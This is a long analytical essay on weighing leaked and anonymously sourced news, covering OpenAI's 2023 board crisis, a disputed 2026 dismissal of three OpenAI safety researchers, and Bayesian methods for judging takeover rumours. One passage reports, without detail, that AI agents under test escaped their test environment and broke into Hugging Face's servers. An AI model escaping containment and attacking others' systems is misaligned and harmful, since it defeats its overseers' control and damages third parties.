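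Sutskever testified that most, and perhaps all, of the screenshots in his memo came from Murati. Toner told the court that concerns from Murati and Sutskever had added materially to the board's own. Murati had already complained of constant panic and changing priorities in a document dated September 2022, which she apparently shared with Altman. In recorded testimony, she said that Altman would tell one person one thing and another "completely the opposite" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026).

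Murati says she had criticised Altman's management but did not support the way the board removed him. She testified that the board had not followed a process people could trust and that OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". She could sincerely have held both views. Toner was less charitable. She said Murati was passive after the firing and waited to see which way the wind would blow, when "she didn't realize that she was the wind".

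Murati's private messages show that she was closer to Altman than outsiders could have known. She and Altman exchanged 78 texts in about 14 hours from Sunday evening, and for at least part of that time she was still the board's interim chief executive. She passed on what the directors were telling her and said she hoped Nadella could "help undo this". A reader who knew only that Murati supported Altman would have been correct, but would not have known why the board had expected her to support its side.

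The board's case against Altman also depended heavily on Murati. Sutskever admitted that he had not checked her claims with the people involved, because "it didn't occur to me". One section of the memo accused Altman of lying to her about a colleague's opinion on a safety review, in a dispute over GPT-4 Turbo. Sutskever had not spoken to the colleague. Under questioning, he said that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review and that, in hindsight, he had not known whether Altman supported or opposed it. Murati was also his source for the claim that the start-up incubator Y Combinator had pushed Altman out of his earlier job there. She had attributed it to another executive, whom Sutskever never asked. The *Washington Post* published a similar story that week, citing three people. Paul Graham, Y Combinator's co-founder, said in 2024 that he had told Altman to choose between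 the incubator and OpenAI, and had not fired him.

So the similar complaints that the outside directors heard from Sutskever and Murati came partly from the same source. But the directors also had some evidence of their own. Toner testified that she learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter, and the directors say Altman had not told them that he owned OpenAI's start-up fund. Sutskever said in his deposition that second-hand knowledge could be useful but was "an invitation for further investigation".

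### What brought Altman back

Axios' *Sam Altman to return as OpenAI CEO* identified the staff letter as the turning point. By the end of Monday, more than 700 of roughly 750 employees had signed it, threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Microsoft had publicly offered to hire them at their existing pay, so they could leave without a pay cut. They also had a financial reason to want the crisis over, because OpenAI had been about to let employees sell shares at a valuation of more than $80 billion. Two industry analysts, Dylan Patel and Daniel Nishball, estimated that some key employees held stakes worth at least $10 million.

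Axios reported that the board expected Altman to campaign for his job but did not foresee how many employees would join him. Sutskever testified that he had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way.

Even so, the threat of resignations does not seem to have been enough alone. On Sunday night, before the letter became public, Altman asked Murati whether it was time to send it to the board. She replied that it "wouldn't matter", because the directors "don't care if everyone quits". By Monday morning she thought the directors were close to resigning, and she told Scott this was because Sutskever had signed. When he changed his mind, the board lost the support of one of its four members, the only one with a senior role inside the company.

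Leaks may have made the letter easier to sign. Opposing the board was less risky for employees if Altman was likely to return, and the weekend's stories gave that impression. Newcomer remarked at the time that the news coverage made his return look certain. But employees could also see colleagues posting heart emojis in his support under their own names, and they were talking to one another all weekend. The board depended on people who were willing to leave and had given them almost no reason to stay, so they probably would not have accepted the firing even if the newspapers had published nothing.

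The final deal was somewhat more balanced than the accounts from Altman's camp had suggested. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, but D'Angelo stayed. Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back at first, and Altman's side accepted an independent investigation into the events that led to the firing.

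## AI lab dismissals in 2026: rival accounts of why people left

Sworn testimony eventually explained much of why OpenAI's board removed Altman in 2023. Nothing comparable exists yet for Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026. Both sides agree that the company fired them, but they disagree about whether the three had done anything wrong and whether OpenAI gave its real reason.

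The dispute followed a security failure in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI then let two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records of the attack. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members* that Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI and that Balesni also worked on the company's investigation. Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

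### What the public heard, and in what order

On Thursday 1 October the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Sinkewicz's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (2026) attributes that claim to the newspaper's unnamed sources. In CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson said an investigation had confirmed that the three broke company procedures, but the quoted part of the statement did not mention an outside organisation.

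The *Journal* at first named nobody. It later added the three names, again from anonymous sources, according to Bot Mutiny's round-up of the coverage, *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). No outlet in the round-up identified the organisation, although one headline called it an "advocacy group" and another a "firm". The updated story also mentioned Korbak's work with METR. None of these outlets had reported that METR received the information, though readers could easily have concluded that it did.

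The researchers did not answer publicly for a week. When they did, they spoke under their own names.

| Date | What appeared | Who stood behind it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 October | The three shared confidential information with an outside safety group | The *Journal*'s unnamed sources |
| 1 October | They mishandled sensitive information | OpenAI |
| By 3 October | Their names | The *Journal*'s unnamed sources |
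| 7 October | A memo told staff that the firings were not about raising concerns | A research leader whom OpenAI did not name |
| 8 October | A four-page letter and separate posts disputed the firings | Korbak, Balesni and Wang |
| 9 October | They "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" | OpenAI |
| Late October | OpenAI had found disappearing messages on their phones | Press reports |

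The memo's date comes from OpenAI, which gave the text to reporters. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the research leader "strongly" agreed with the recommendations from the three, so the company had evidently seen them before the letter became public. If the date is right, OpenAI's staff read the company's answer a day before the letter came out.

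### What they did, whether it broke a rule, and why OpenAI acted

Much of the coverage was about whether OpenAI had fired leakers or whistleblowers. That question combines three separate issues: what the researchers did, whether it broke a rule, and why the company acted. An employee can share a document without breaking any rule, and a company can punish a real breach mainly to get rid of a critic.

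The two sides seem to disagree least about what happened, because each researcher has acknowledged some of the conduct at issue.

| Researcher | Acknowledged conduct | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Communicated closely with METR | The way Korbak communicated with METR, with no details |
| Balesni | Shared materials after removing sensitive details | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations |
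| Wang | Opened a sensitive email in an executive's inbox by mistake | Accessing the executive's email |

If Wang is right about the reason OpenAI gave her, her dismissal had nothing to do with an outside organisation, and the *Journal*'s sources for the first report either were wrong about one of the three or left out the main accusation against her. OpenAI's statement to the *Journal* was vaguer than the anonymous account but may have been more accurate, because it referred to policies on "accessing and handling" sensitive information, and "accessing" covers Wang's case.

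All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company and deny leaking to The Information, which had published concerns on 1 September about whether people could still monitor OpenAI's newest model. Their letter referred to "various versions of events circulating" among staff, so they were apparently answering office rumours as well as the press.

It is harder to judge whether they broke a rule, because OpenAI has not said which rules it means. It did not directly answer when TechCrunch asked, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). The three wrote that policies for the Hugging Face inquiry "were being developed in real time", which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's claim of "clear policies". Balesni says in his defence that he checked with his managers. That would be a strong defence, though managers can approve things they have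 no authority to approve.

Wang says OpenAI had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, that she asked the IT department to remove that access when she no longer needed it, and that she told the executive about the email "within minutes". A company could still call this a breach, since permission to use an inbox for recruiting is not permission to read everything in it. Her prompt admission would make the breach less serious, and would make dismissal look harsh if OpenAI had no other reason for it.

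OpenAI told NPR that the three had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. "Went beyond" implies that this work was part of the problem, which supports what Korbak and Balesni say they were told. But their accounts may be incomplete, because people who have just lost their jobs have little reason to list every complaint against them.

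The two sides are furthest apart on the last claim, about motive. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its "near-term interests", as quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI says the decision was not about safety concerns or speaking out. All three had publicly raised safety concerns or called for slower AI development in September, so the company knew their views.

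The timing of the dismissals is suspicious, but it doesn't establish the motive. Two days before the *Journal*'s story, the *New York Times* had described how OpenAI executives disregarded warnings from their own staff, and in the same week OpenAI cancelled the launch of a model over safety concerns. The company might have dismissed people then to silence critics, or because it was alarmed by a run of leaks and had started checking who was talking to whom.

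Each side also made an argument that proves less than it seems to. Balesni invited OpenAI to put its specific concerns in writing and predicted that it would not, claiming the firing was a pretext. But employers often refuse to give details even when they have a good case. OpenAI pointed out that it agreed with the researchers' recommendations, but it could easily have agreed with them and still wanted the researchers gone.

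### The advantage of the first account

OpenAI may not have chosen to give its account first, since the *Journal* had the story and would have asked for comment. But the company was much better prepared than the researchers, who had just lost their jobs and, by Korbak's account, had received nothing in writing. It had finished an investigation and had spokespeople to describe it. For a week reporters had an accusation, an official statement that seemed to support it, and no reply from the researchers.

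TechCrunch, Quartz, Fox Business and Decrypt all based their stories on the *Journal*'s, so readers who saw all five headlines learned little more about the accusation than those who saw one.

First explanations are also hard to dislodge. In a 1994 experiment, the psychologists Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert gave people a series of messages about a warehouse fire. An early message said that a closet held paint and gas cylinders, and a later one said the closet had been empty. Many readers went on blaming the paint and gas, though less so when the correction came with another possible cause. This suggests that someone accused in the press does better to offer a different explanation than to issue a bare denial. Korbak, Balesni and Wang each offered a different explanation, but a week late.

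Even some of the researchers' supporters repeated part of the first account. On 29 October, twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to Altman in the researchers' defence. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Democrats objected to OpenAI firing "apparent whistleblowers" for "sharing information with an outside AI safety group". This was the anonymous sources' description of what happened, and the Democrats repeated it three weeks after Wang had given a quite different reason for her own dismissal.

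The whistleblower label also went beyond the available evidence. By 3 October, Greg Casar, the Texas congressman who led the letter, had said "Looks like they're firing whistleblowers", though none of the three had yet spoken and nobody outside the company had reported what the information was. OpenAI gained an early advantage by giving its version first, but a rival version still spread among people already inclined to distrust the company.

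It is unclear who the *Journal*'s sources were. The accusation suited OpenAI, and the people who ran the investigation knew most about it, so the story could have been planted. But colleagues who noticed three sudden absences and heard some explanation for them could have told the paper much the same thing.

### What each side was free to say

American employers generally don't have to explain a dismissal to the public, and a false, specific accusation against a named person can lead to a defamation suit. "Violated clear policies" is much harder to disprove than "sent this document to that organisation on this date". Details can also expose the information the company says it is protecting. An unnamed source can supply the specific accusation without committing the company to it, so vague statements would probably be accompanied by detailed leaks even if nobody had planned it.

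Dismissed staff usually remain bound by confidentiality agreements, so a researcher accused of sharing a sensitive document can't publish it to show that it was harmless. When eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind complained about such agreements in 2024, Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that they offered few details. That criticism is fair, but people bound by confidentiality tend to sound vague.

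OpenAI once also asked departing employees to sign lifelong promises not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice in 2024 after it became public. Korbak, Balesni and Wang criticised OpenAI openly within days, so they had probably not signed anything similar.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects certain safety employees of large AI developers who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or to people inside the company with authority over the problem. The law does not list outside evaluators such as METR, so someone who took a serious warning there could be a whistleblower in the ordinary sense and still not have this protection.

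SB 53 also handles mixed motives in a useful way, because the court does not have to find a single true motive. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate reasons.

### Two earlier dismissals at OpenAI

In April 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI had fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* relayed the story and added that Aschenbrenner was an ally of Sutskever, who had helped remove Altman the previous November. In a podcast interview that June, Aschenbrenner said the supposed leak was a document about preparing for advanced AI, which he had sent to three outside researchers for feedback after taking out what he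 thought was sensitive. He also said he had annoyed the company by warning board members about its poor security. OpenAI denied that his concerns had led to his dismissal.

*OpenAI 8 the right to warn*, a blog post about the affair, rightly introduced these details as true "at least according to Leopold". Still, his description of the leak is very similar to Balesni's, which makes it more plausible that OpenAI treats as leaks some exchanges that safety researchers regard as ordinary collaboration. The precedent also helps the company, because by 2026 its safety staff had good reason to know that sharing an edited document could get them fired.

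In a case from February 2026, KFGO, an American radio station, summarised a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had fired a senior safety executive after she opposed the release of AI erotica on ChatGPT. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, and she called the allegation "absolutely false". The "after" in the headline is accurate if she objected before she was fired, but many readers will take it to mean "because", which is the point in dispute. Unlike in October, the two sides also disagree about whether the alleged misconduct happened.

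Records of the discrimination complaint, including its date and any witnesses, would be the best evidence in that case. A complaint made before she objected to the product would support OpenAI's account, while one that appeared only afterwards would be more suspicious, though it could still be true.

### What would settle the October dispute

| Question | Most useful evidence |
|---|---|
| What did the three do? | Messages and files held by METR or Redwood; access logs for the executive's inbox; Wang's request to the IT department |
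| Did it break a rule? | The policies as they stood on the day; managers' approvals; the terms on which METR and Redwood had access |
| Why did OpenAI act? | When the investigation began and who ordered it; the decision-makers' messages; how OpenAI treated similar breaches by people who had not criticised it |

How OpenAI treated other employees who did the same thing may be the most revealing evidence. Organisations tolerate a great deal of leaking, as Pozen found in government, so an employer that wants to remove a critic can often find a genuine breach. OpenAI's explanation would look much weaker if it had only warned the others, while the claim of retaliation would look much weaker if it had fired them too.

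According to later press reports summarised by Constantin, OpenAI checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood. OpenAI had invited Redwood to examine its records, so it may have objected less to the researchers talking to Redwood than to the channel they used. That could explain why Korbak was told of a complaint about "the way" he communicated, although he mentioned METR, not Redwood.

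The setting alone doesn't show what was in the messages, since some people use it to hide things and others leave it on out of habit. It could also make the dispute permanently harder to resolve, because deleted messages can't be used as evidence for or against the researchers unless somebody kept copies.

The House Democrats asked OpenAI to explain by 13 November what the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal. Specific answers would narrow the dispute but would still be only OpenAI's account. A lawsuit could do more, because both sides would have to hand over documents and testify. METR could also clear up part of the dispute, but it declined to comment.

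### What a reader could reasonably have believed in the first week

Between 1 and 7 October, a forecaster could be nearly certain that the three had left involuntarily, since OpenAI had confirmed the departures and blamed misconduct. The company had probably also found something it could describe as a breach, because inventing an investigation would have been reckless when it was already under so much scrutiny.

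The claim that they had shared confidential information with an outside group deserved much less confidence. It was perhaps somewhat more likely than not to be true of at least one of them, since the *Journal* had sources and OpenAI had not disowned the story, but it was less likely to be true of all three. There was even less evidence about motive. Aschenbrenner's case was a reason to take the possibility of retaliation seriously, but also to think that OpenAI enforced strict rules on sharing information.

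By 2 October, a regulator could have seen that the public still didn't know which policy was at issue, who received the material or what it was. It could have asked OpenAI to preserve its records without deciding who was right. Whether the firing was retaliation is a poor question for forecasters because people may never agree on the answer. A better question is whether OpenAI will end its work with METR, which Balesni feared it would do using the dismissals as an excuse, since outsiders will be able to see whether METR still has access.

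## How far one report should move a forecast

In the first week of October 2026, readers of the OpenAI story had one anonymous accusation and no reply from the accused. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability, splits the question of how far to believe such a story into two easier ones: how likely the story was to appear if its claim was true, and how likely if the claim was false.

The rule is simplest when stated in odds, which are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. A 20 percent chance is odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25.

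new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

likelihood ratio = P(report | claim true) / P(report | claim false)

The vertical bar means "if". A ratio of 1 leaves the forecast unchanged, and a higher ratio raises it. The probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds.

Suppose a company in takeover talks has a 30 percent chance in a given month of a news story saying so, and a company not in talks has a 2.5 percent chance of the same story. The story is then 12 times as likely when there are talks as when there are none. Now suppose the company has an adviser who wants to attract rival bidders. If there are talks, the adviser's calls to reporters might raise the chance of a story to 60 percent. If there are none, the adviser still has a reason to describe a friendly lunch as talks, which might raise the chance to 20 percent. The story is now only 3 times as likely when there are talks.

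The adviser's interest made the story more likely to appear whether it was true or false, but it raised the chance much more if the story was false. If the motive had doubled both chances, the ratio would have stayed at 12. So a source is a problem when they gain from readers believing the story even if it is false, but wanting a true story told is not a problem in itself.

The ratio also has a ceiling, because its numerator can't exceed 1. If a camp would put out a story one time in three even when it was false, the ratio is at most 3.

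Sellers in takeovers often have this kind of motive. According to Cass Business School's *Leaked information on M&A deals leads to higher valuations*, the median takeover premium in 2016 was 38 percent for targets whose deals had leaked and 26 percent for the rest. Those medians are unadjusted, and Ahern and Sosyura found no difference in total premium after allowing for the type of deal, but a seller who believes that leaks raise the price still has a motive to leak. The FCA's *Primary Market Bulletin 54* (2025), a newsletter from the British financial regulator, describes apparently deliberate leaks that a target's board had rejected an approach but that a higher offer was likely. A seller would want bidders to believe this whether or not it was true.

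### Why biased sources convey less

Economists call a message *cheap talk* if the speaker gives up nothing to send it and nobody can hold the speaker to it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an informed speaker and a listener who must act on what the speaker says. It finds that the speaker will blur the message, and that it can convey more when the two want similar things.

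Suppose a target's banker knows the lowest price the board would accept. Readers know only that it lies between $10 and $20 a share, with every price equally likely. The banker always wants readers to believe the price is $1 higher than it is. If readers took exact figures at face value, a banker who knew the price was $12 would say $13. Readers would learn to subtract a dollar, the banker would start saying $14, and soon readers could learn nothing from exact figures.

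A vaguer message can still be credible. Suppose the banker says only "low", for prices below $13, or "high", for prices above it. Readers who hear "low" will guess $11.50, the middle of that range, and readers who hear "high" will guess $16.50. A banker who knows that the price is $12 would like readers to guess $13. The guess after "low" is $1.50 below that and the guess after "high" is $3.50 above it, so the banker truthfully says "low". The dividing line has to be at $13 because a banker with that price wants readers to guess $14, which is halfway between the two guesses, and so has no reason to prefer either message.

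With a bias of 50 cents, the banker could credibly distinguish three ranges. If the bias is $2.50 or more, the banker can't credibly distinguish even two, so readers should ignore the banker.

Real leaks carry some risk for the source. A reporter may stop taking calls from a source who lied, and the FCA can impose unlimited fines for unlawfully disclosing inside information. These risks should keep some sources honest or quiet. But a source faces these consequences only if somebody finds out, and a director fighting for control of the company may not care whether a reporter trusts him next year.

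### A worked example

The numbers below are invented to show the method. A forecaster thinks there is a 20 percent chance that two companies are in takeover talks. Then three pieces of news arrive.

| News | Likelihood ratio | Odds | Chance that the talks are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 0.25 | 20% |
| A report from the target's side, which benefits from it | 3 | 0.75 | 43% |
| A similar story in another outlet, from the same camp | 1.2 | 0.90 | 47% |
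| A confirmation from the bidder's side, against its interest | 8 | 7.20 | 88% |

The ratio for the other outlet's story is low because the forecaster has already read the first one, so the ratio depends on how likely the second story was once the first had appeared. If the talks are real, there was perhaps a 60 percent chance that a rival paper would call the same banker and print the same claim. If they are not, the chance might be 50 percent, because the banker would probably repeat the claim anyway. Dividing 60 by 50 gives 1.2. A forecaster who treated the two stories as independent would multiply the odds by 3 again and reach 69 percent instead of 47.

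*A model of expertise* (2001), which extends the cheap-talk model to a decision-maker who hears two experts in turn, gives some theoretical support for this. When both experts lean the same way, hearing both is never better than hearing one. When they lean in opposite directions, hearing both always helps, and letting them rebut each other can sometimes bring out the whole truth. I would still give the other outlet a little weight, because real sources know different things and its reporter may have caught a misunderstanding. A follow-up that adds a new fact deserves more weight than one that repeats the old ones.

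The confirmation carries so much weight only because it hurts the bidder. Shareholders in the target who learn of the talks will expect a higher price, so someone on the bidder's side has little reason to invent them. Forecasters should check this assumption, since two opponents can both benefit from the same falsehood. A commenter on Zvi Mowshowitz's *How to Bounded Distrust*, a blogger's guide to reading the news, gives the example of a small terrorist group and the government fighting it, which may both want the public to think the group is powerful. Bidders sometimes want publicity too. According to an article from Cass Business School, news of an approach can lead shareholders to ask why a board is moving slowly. If the bidder in the example had that motive, a ratio of 2 might be more realistic, and the final figure would be 64 percent.

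The starting figure must also be the chance before any story appeared. The 33 percent base rate for takeover rumours comes from companies that newspapers had already written about, and it measures bids rather than talks. Starting from 33 percent and multiplying by 3 would count the story twice. It is easy to make the same mistake with a share price or a prediction market that has had an hour to react to the story.

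### From the report to the outcome

An 88 percent chance that the companies are talking is not an 88 percent chance of a deal. Round it down to 85 to allow for generous guesses, and suppose that a deal follows 40 percent of real talks and 3 percent of other cases. Then

P(deal) = 0.85 × 0.40 + 0.15 × 0.03 = 0.34

The forecast chance of a deal is 34 percent. It would rise to only 38 percent if the forecaster became 95 percent sure of the talks, and to 40 percent if the forecaster became certain. At this stage, information about financing, regulators and the attitude of large shareholders would be more useful than another source who has heard about the talks.

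The gap can be even wider when the leak comes from an outvoted minority on a committee, as many leaks from the European Central Bank probably did.

### Reports that change what they describe

The 40 percent in that calculation should be the chance of a deal if the talks are real *and public*. Publication can lower that chance, though nobody knows precisely by how much. Alperovych and colleagues estimate that leaks cut the chance of closing by about 26 percent, and suggest that leaks upset employees, customers and suppliers and make the negotiators mistrust each other. An earlier version, *M&A Rumors* (Alperovych, Cumming and Groh, 2017), put the reduction at 37 to 41 percent. Cass, using different data, found that leaked deals in 2010–11 were only 9 percent less likely to complete.

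If private talks succeed half the time and publication cuts that rate by 26 percent, the chance of success falls to 37 percent. A forecaster should make this adjustment if the 50 percent came from deals that stayed secret, but not if it came from leaked deals, because that figure already reflects the effect of publication.

Publication can also bring about a deal. The reports about Warner in October 2025 led Netflix to call, and even a false story could prompt a real buyer to come forward. If that possibility raised the 3 percent in the example to 8, the forecast would rise by less than one point, because the talks are probably real. The effect would be larger for a story that was probably false.

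The effect can be much larger in a leadership contest. Suppose a challenger needs 81 signatures. Forty MPs will sign whatever happens, and another 50 will sign only if they think the challenge is more likely than not to succeed. He gets 90 signatures if those 50 expect success and 40 if they expect failure, so either expectation proves correct. A false report that he already has enough signatures could therefore get him the ones he needs, and a false report that he is far short could make the challenge fail.

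In such a contest, whether MPs believe the report may matter more than whether it is accurate. Forecasters can watch for the first signs that MPs believe it, such as a cautious minister resigning or a loyalist declining an interview. The forecast is also likely to be unstable. In this example, a 50 percent chance would mean that either expectation is equally likely to take hold, and a single public defection could settle which one does.

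### Denials, silence and detail

An ordinary denial moves the odds very little, because a company has much the same reason to issue one whether or not it has a secret. If 50 percent of companies in talks and 60 percent of companies not in talks would issue a denial, a denial multiplies the odds of talks by 0.83. That would reduce the 47 percent in the worked example to 43 percent.

A binding denial can lower a forecast a long way. Suppose that 2 percent of companies planning a bid would rule one out under Rule 2.8, against 30 percent of those with no such plan. The denial is then 15 times as likely to come from a company with no plan, so a 47 percent chance that a bid is planned falls to about 6 percent. The six-month bar on bidding also lowers the chance of a deal, even if the talks were real.

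The available data include too few denials to tell us much about their effect. In Ahern and Sosyura's figures, the odds of a bid were about 0.37 times as high after a denial as after "no comment", but the margin of error runs from roughly 0.06 to 2.2. A denial could therefore be nearly decisive evidence against a bid, or even evidence for one.

Targets declined to comment in 46 percent of the takeover stories, and another 38 percent of stories did not mention asking them. The odds of a bid were about the same in both groups, so readers seem to learn nothing from a "no comment". Silence means more when someone has a duty to speak, as BP would have had if Shell had approached it.

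The lack of any story is also weak evidence. *Active Market, Fewer Secrets* (2026), by H/Advisors Abernathy, a consultancy that advises companies on publicity around mergers, found that 42 percent of 678 large deals announced in 2025 had leaked beforehand. If false stories are rare, silence just before a possible announcement therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 0.58, the share of deals that did not leak. That reduces a 20 percent chance of a deal to 13 percent. Among deals worth more than $10 billion, 63 percent leaked, so silence would reduce the same chance to 8 percent. Silence months ahead is weaker evidence, because 40 percent of the leaks came in the last two weeks before the announcement.

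Specific detail usually makes a report more credible, but a source can fake it. Suppose 60 percent of true stories include a price and 30 percent of false ones do. A price then doubles the odds that a story is true. Once sources notice that reporters and traders like prices, they will add them to false stories too. If 55 percent of false stories include a price, it multiplies the odds by only about 1.1.

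The most useful details are those that somebody could soon check and would be glad to contradict. If a source falsely says that the board will meet on Thursday to vote, others can show within days that the story is wrong. A false claim that the bidder may pay about $30 can survive for months, because the source can say that the talks broke down if no offer comes. The vote is a more useful detail than the meeting, since a careful liar could know that the board meets every Thursday.

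### Bounded distrust

All this assumes that the outlet honestly reported what its sources told it. *Bounded Distrust*, a 2022 essay on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that readers can often rely on an outlet they consider biased, because it misleads only within limits they can learn.

Alexander imagines a liberal who distrusts Fox News and sees it report a mass shooting at Yankee Stadium, with live footage. The liberal should believe the report because, although Fox may slant its coverage, inventing a shooting would cause a scandal far beyond the usual complaints about bias. Alexander's example for conservatives is a *Washington Post* article suggesting that Abraham Lincoln admired Karl Marx, partly on the grounds that Lincoln read a newspaper that published Marx. Most of the article's sentences were literally true, but it left a false impression. A conservative who recognized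 this could still believe the *Post* when it reported that the 2020 election was not rigged, because every major institution had examined that claim, while only a few people checked the Lincoln article.

In terms of Bayes' rule, these limits lower the chance that an outlet will print certain kinds of falsehood. They give good reason to believe that a reputable paper's sources exist and said roughly what it printed, but much weaker reason to believe that those sources told the truth. Even a conscientious reporter can't always tell when a well-placed source is lying. Under Mowshowitz's rules, an article may repeat any claim without checking it, as long as it attributes the claim to a source, but that description is too harsh on agencies with rules like Reuters'.

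The limits also make exact wording informative. Alexander describes savvy Soviet citizens who heard the government promise a "good" harvest instead of a "glorious" one and prepared for famine. Mowshowitz's guide suggests assuming that an article makes the strongest claim its evidence allows. By that logic, a paper that writes "early talks" could not establish that the talks were advanced, and one that writes "exploring options" may not have established that any talks took place.

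Mowshowitz accepts the core of the argument but thinks Alexander's version is out of date. *On Bounded Distrust*, a long reply from 2022, says that the old rules mostly held in 1995 and might still have seemed to hold in 2015, but that outlets are now punished less for breaking them. Alexander writes of the lines that outlets won't cross that "we all know where they are". Mowshowitz, who follows the news for a living, is not confident of knowing. The two would still reach nearly the same verdict on the stadium. Even if there were no footage and the network had a motive to call the event a mass shooting, Mowshowitz's confidence would fall only to about 95 percent.

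A more serious objection in control contests is what Mowshowitz calls the "One Time". People who normally protect their credibility may sacrifice it all at once if the stakes are high enough. An outlet will seldom do this over a merger, because it has to publish again the next day. But a chief executive about to lose the company, or an aide to a falling prime minister, may never have a better reason to exploit a reporter's trust. A source's good record is therefore least reassuring when the contest is about to be decided.

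Alexander admits that trusting one's own sense of the rules is "playing with fire" and that people who lack the skill may be safer distrusting everything. There is also hardly any evidence that the skill works. One commenter on Mowshowitz's guide proposed a trial in which volunteers would apply the rules to unfamiliar articles and then research what had happened. Another applied the rules to a single Reuters story about the storming of government buildings in Brazil in January 2023. The story mentioned no frightened or injured staff, so the rules implied that the buildings were largely empty, and a Vox article confirmed that Congress was in recess. However, the same commenter thought that another inference from the rules looked like a conspiracy theory.

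In *OpenAI #16* (2026), Mowshowitz later applied the idea to a *New Yorker* investigation of Sam Altman. He judged the article mostly fair and fully within the rules, but written to "make it look suspicious". A forecaster can use the individual facts in such an article but discount the impression it leaves, since its writers chose which facts to include.

### Where the ratios could come from

To estimate a likelihood ratio from past cases, a researcher has to count both the true claims and the false claims that produced reports. Most published figures cover only one of these. H/Advisors Abernathy's 42 percent is the numerator, the chance of a leak if a deal is coming. The consultancy counted only announced deals, so it has no figure for stories about deals that never happened. The ratio would be 14 if 3 percent of comparable companies without a deal attracted such a story, but 3 if 14 percent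 did.

Leaving out rumours that came to nothing also makes reporters look more accurate than they are. H/Advisors Abernathy found that the first story named the right buyer in 67 percent of leaked deals. In Ahern and Sosyura's sample, which includes failed rumours, the figure was 15 percent. Counting only the rumours that led to a bid would raise that to about 45 percent, so leaving out the failures explains most of the difference between the two studies.

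Alperovych and colleagues (2017) report how often rumours preceded both completed and failed deals, which few studies do. The rates were 17.3 percent for completed deals and 55.2 percent for failed ones, giving a likelihood ratio of 0.31 for completion. In the later version of their data, 66 percent of deals closed. Applying the ratio to that base rate gives a rumoured deal a 38 percent chance of closing, close to the 40 percent in the worked example. This agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because the database probably omits deals that died without anyone hearing of them, which would make rumours seem a worse sign than they are.

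Ahern and Sosyura's multipliers are the best guide to weighing the features of a story, but they are easy to misuse. Reports of active talks have a multiplier of 3.7 relative to pure speculation, but only about 2.2 relative to the average rumour. A forecaster who starts at the average rumour's 33 percent and multiplies the odds by 3.7 gets 65 percent instead of 52.

A reporter's record can also supply a ratio, but only if the reporter has written enough stories. Ahern and Sosyura estimated that the odds of a bid were about six times as high when Dennis Berman of the *Wall Street Journal* wrote the scoop. The same calculation implies odds more than two million times lower for his colleague Robert Frank, although three of Frank's 13 scoops were followed by a bid. Those three probably dropped out of the calculation because other information about them was missing.

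No comparable counts exist for leadership fights or boardroom ousters, so forecasters have to guess both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio. They should check how much the answer changes if those guesses are wrong.

In the worked example, replacing the ratios of 3, 1.2 and 8 with 1.5, 1.1 and 4 reduces the chance that the talks are real from 88 to 62 percent. Replacing them with 6, 1.4 and 16 raises it to 97 percent. Across these cases, the forecast chance of a deal ranges only from 26 to 39 percent. Changing the share of real talks that end in a deal has a larger effect. Lowering that share from 40 to 25 percent cuts the forecast from 34 to 22 percent, and raising it to 60 percent increases the forecast to 51 percent.

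## Working practices for analysts and policymakers

Without published counts for leadership fights and boardroom ousters, forecasters have to build their own record. The simplest way is to keep a log and fill in an entry when a story appears, before anyone knows how the contest will end. Researchers have tested some of the habits behind the log proposed below, but not the log as a whole.

### A log of reports

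A story often contains several claims, and each needs its own row because a report can be right about an offer but wrong about the price. The example row below is laid out vertically and uses invented companies and figures.

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Exact claim | Kestrel has made a written offer for Alderbrook |
| First published | Monday 9 March, 6:40 p.m. |
| Outlet and reporter | A national business daily; the reporter has 11 earlier rows in the log |
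| Attribution phrase | "People familiar with the matter" |
| Likely side | Alderbrook's advisers (70 percent sure) |
| Who gains if readers believe it | Alderbrook's shareholders, and directors who want a rival bid |
| Repeats an earlier story? | No; a news agency followed at 8:05 p.m. and added nothing |
| Chance that the claim is true | 25% before the story, 60% after |
| Chance that Kestrel buys Alderbrook by 31 December | 8% before, 18% after |
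| What will settle it | Company filings; check on 30 June and 31 December |
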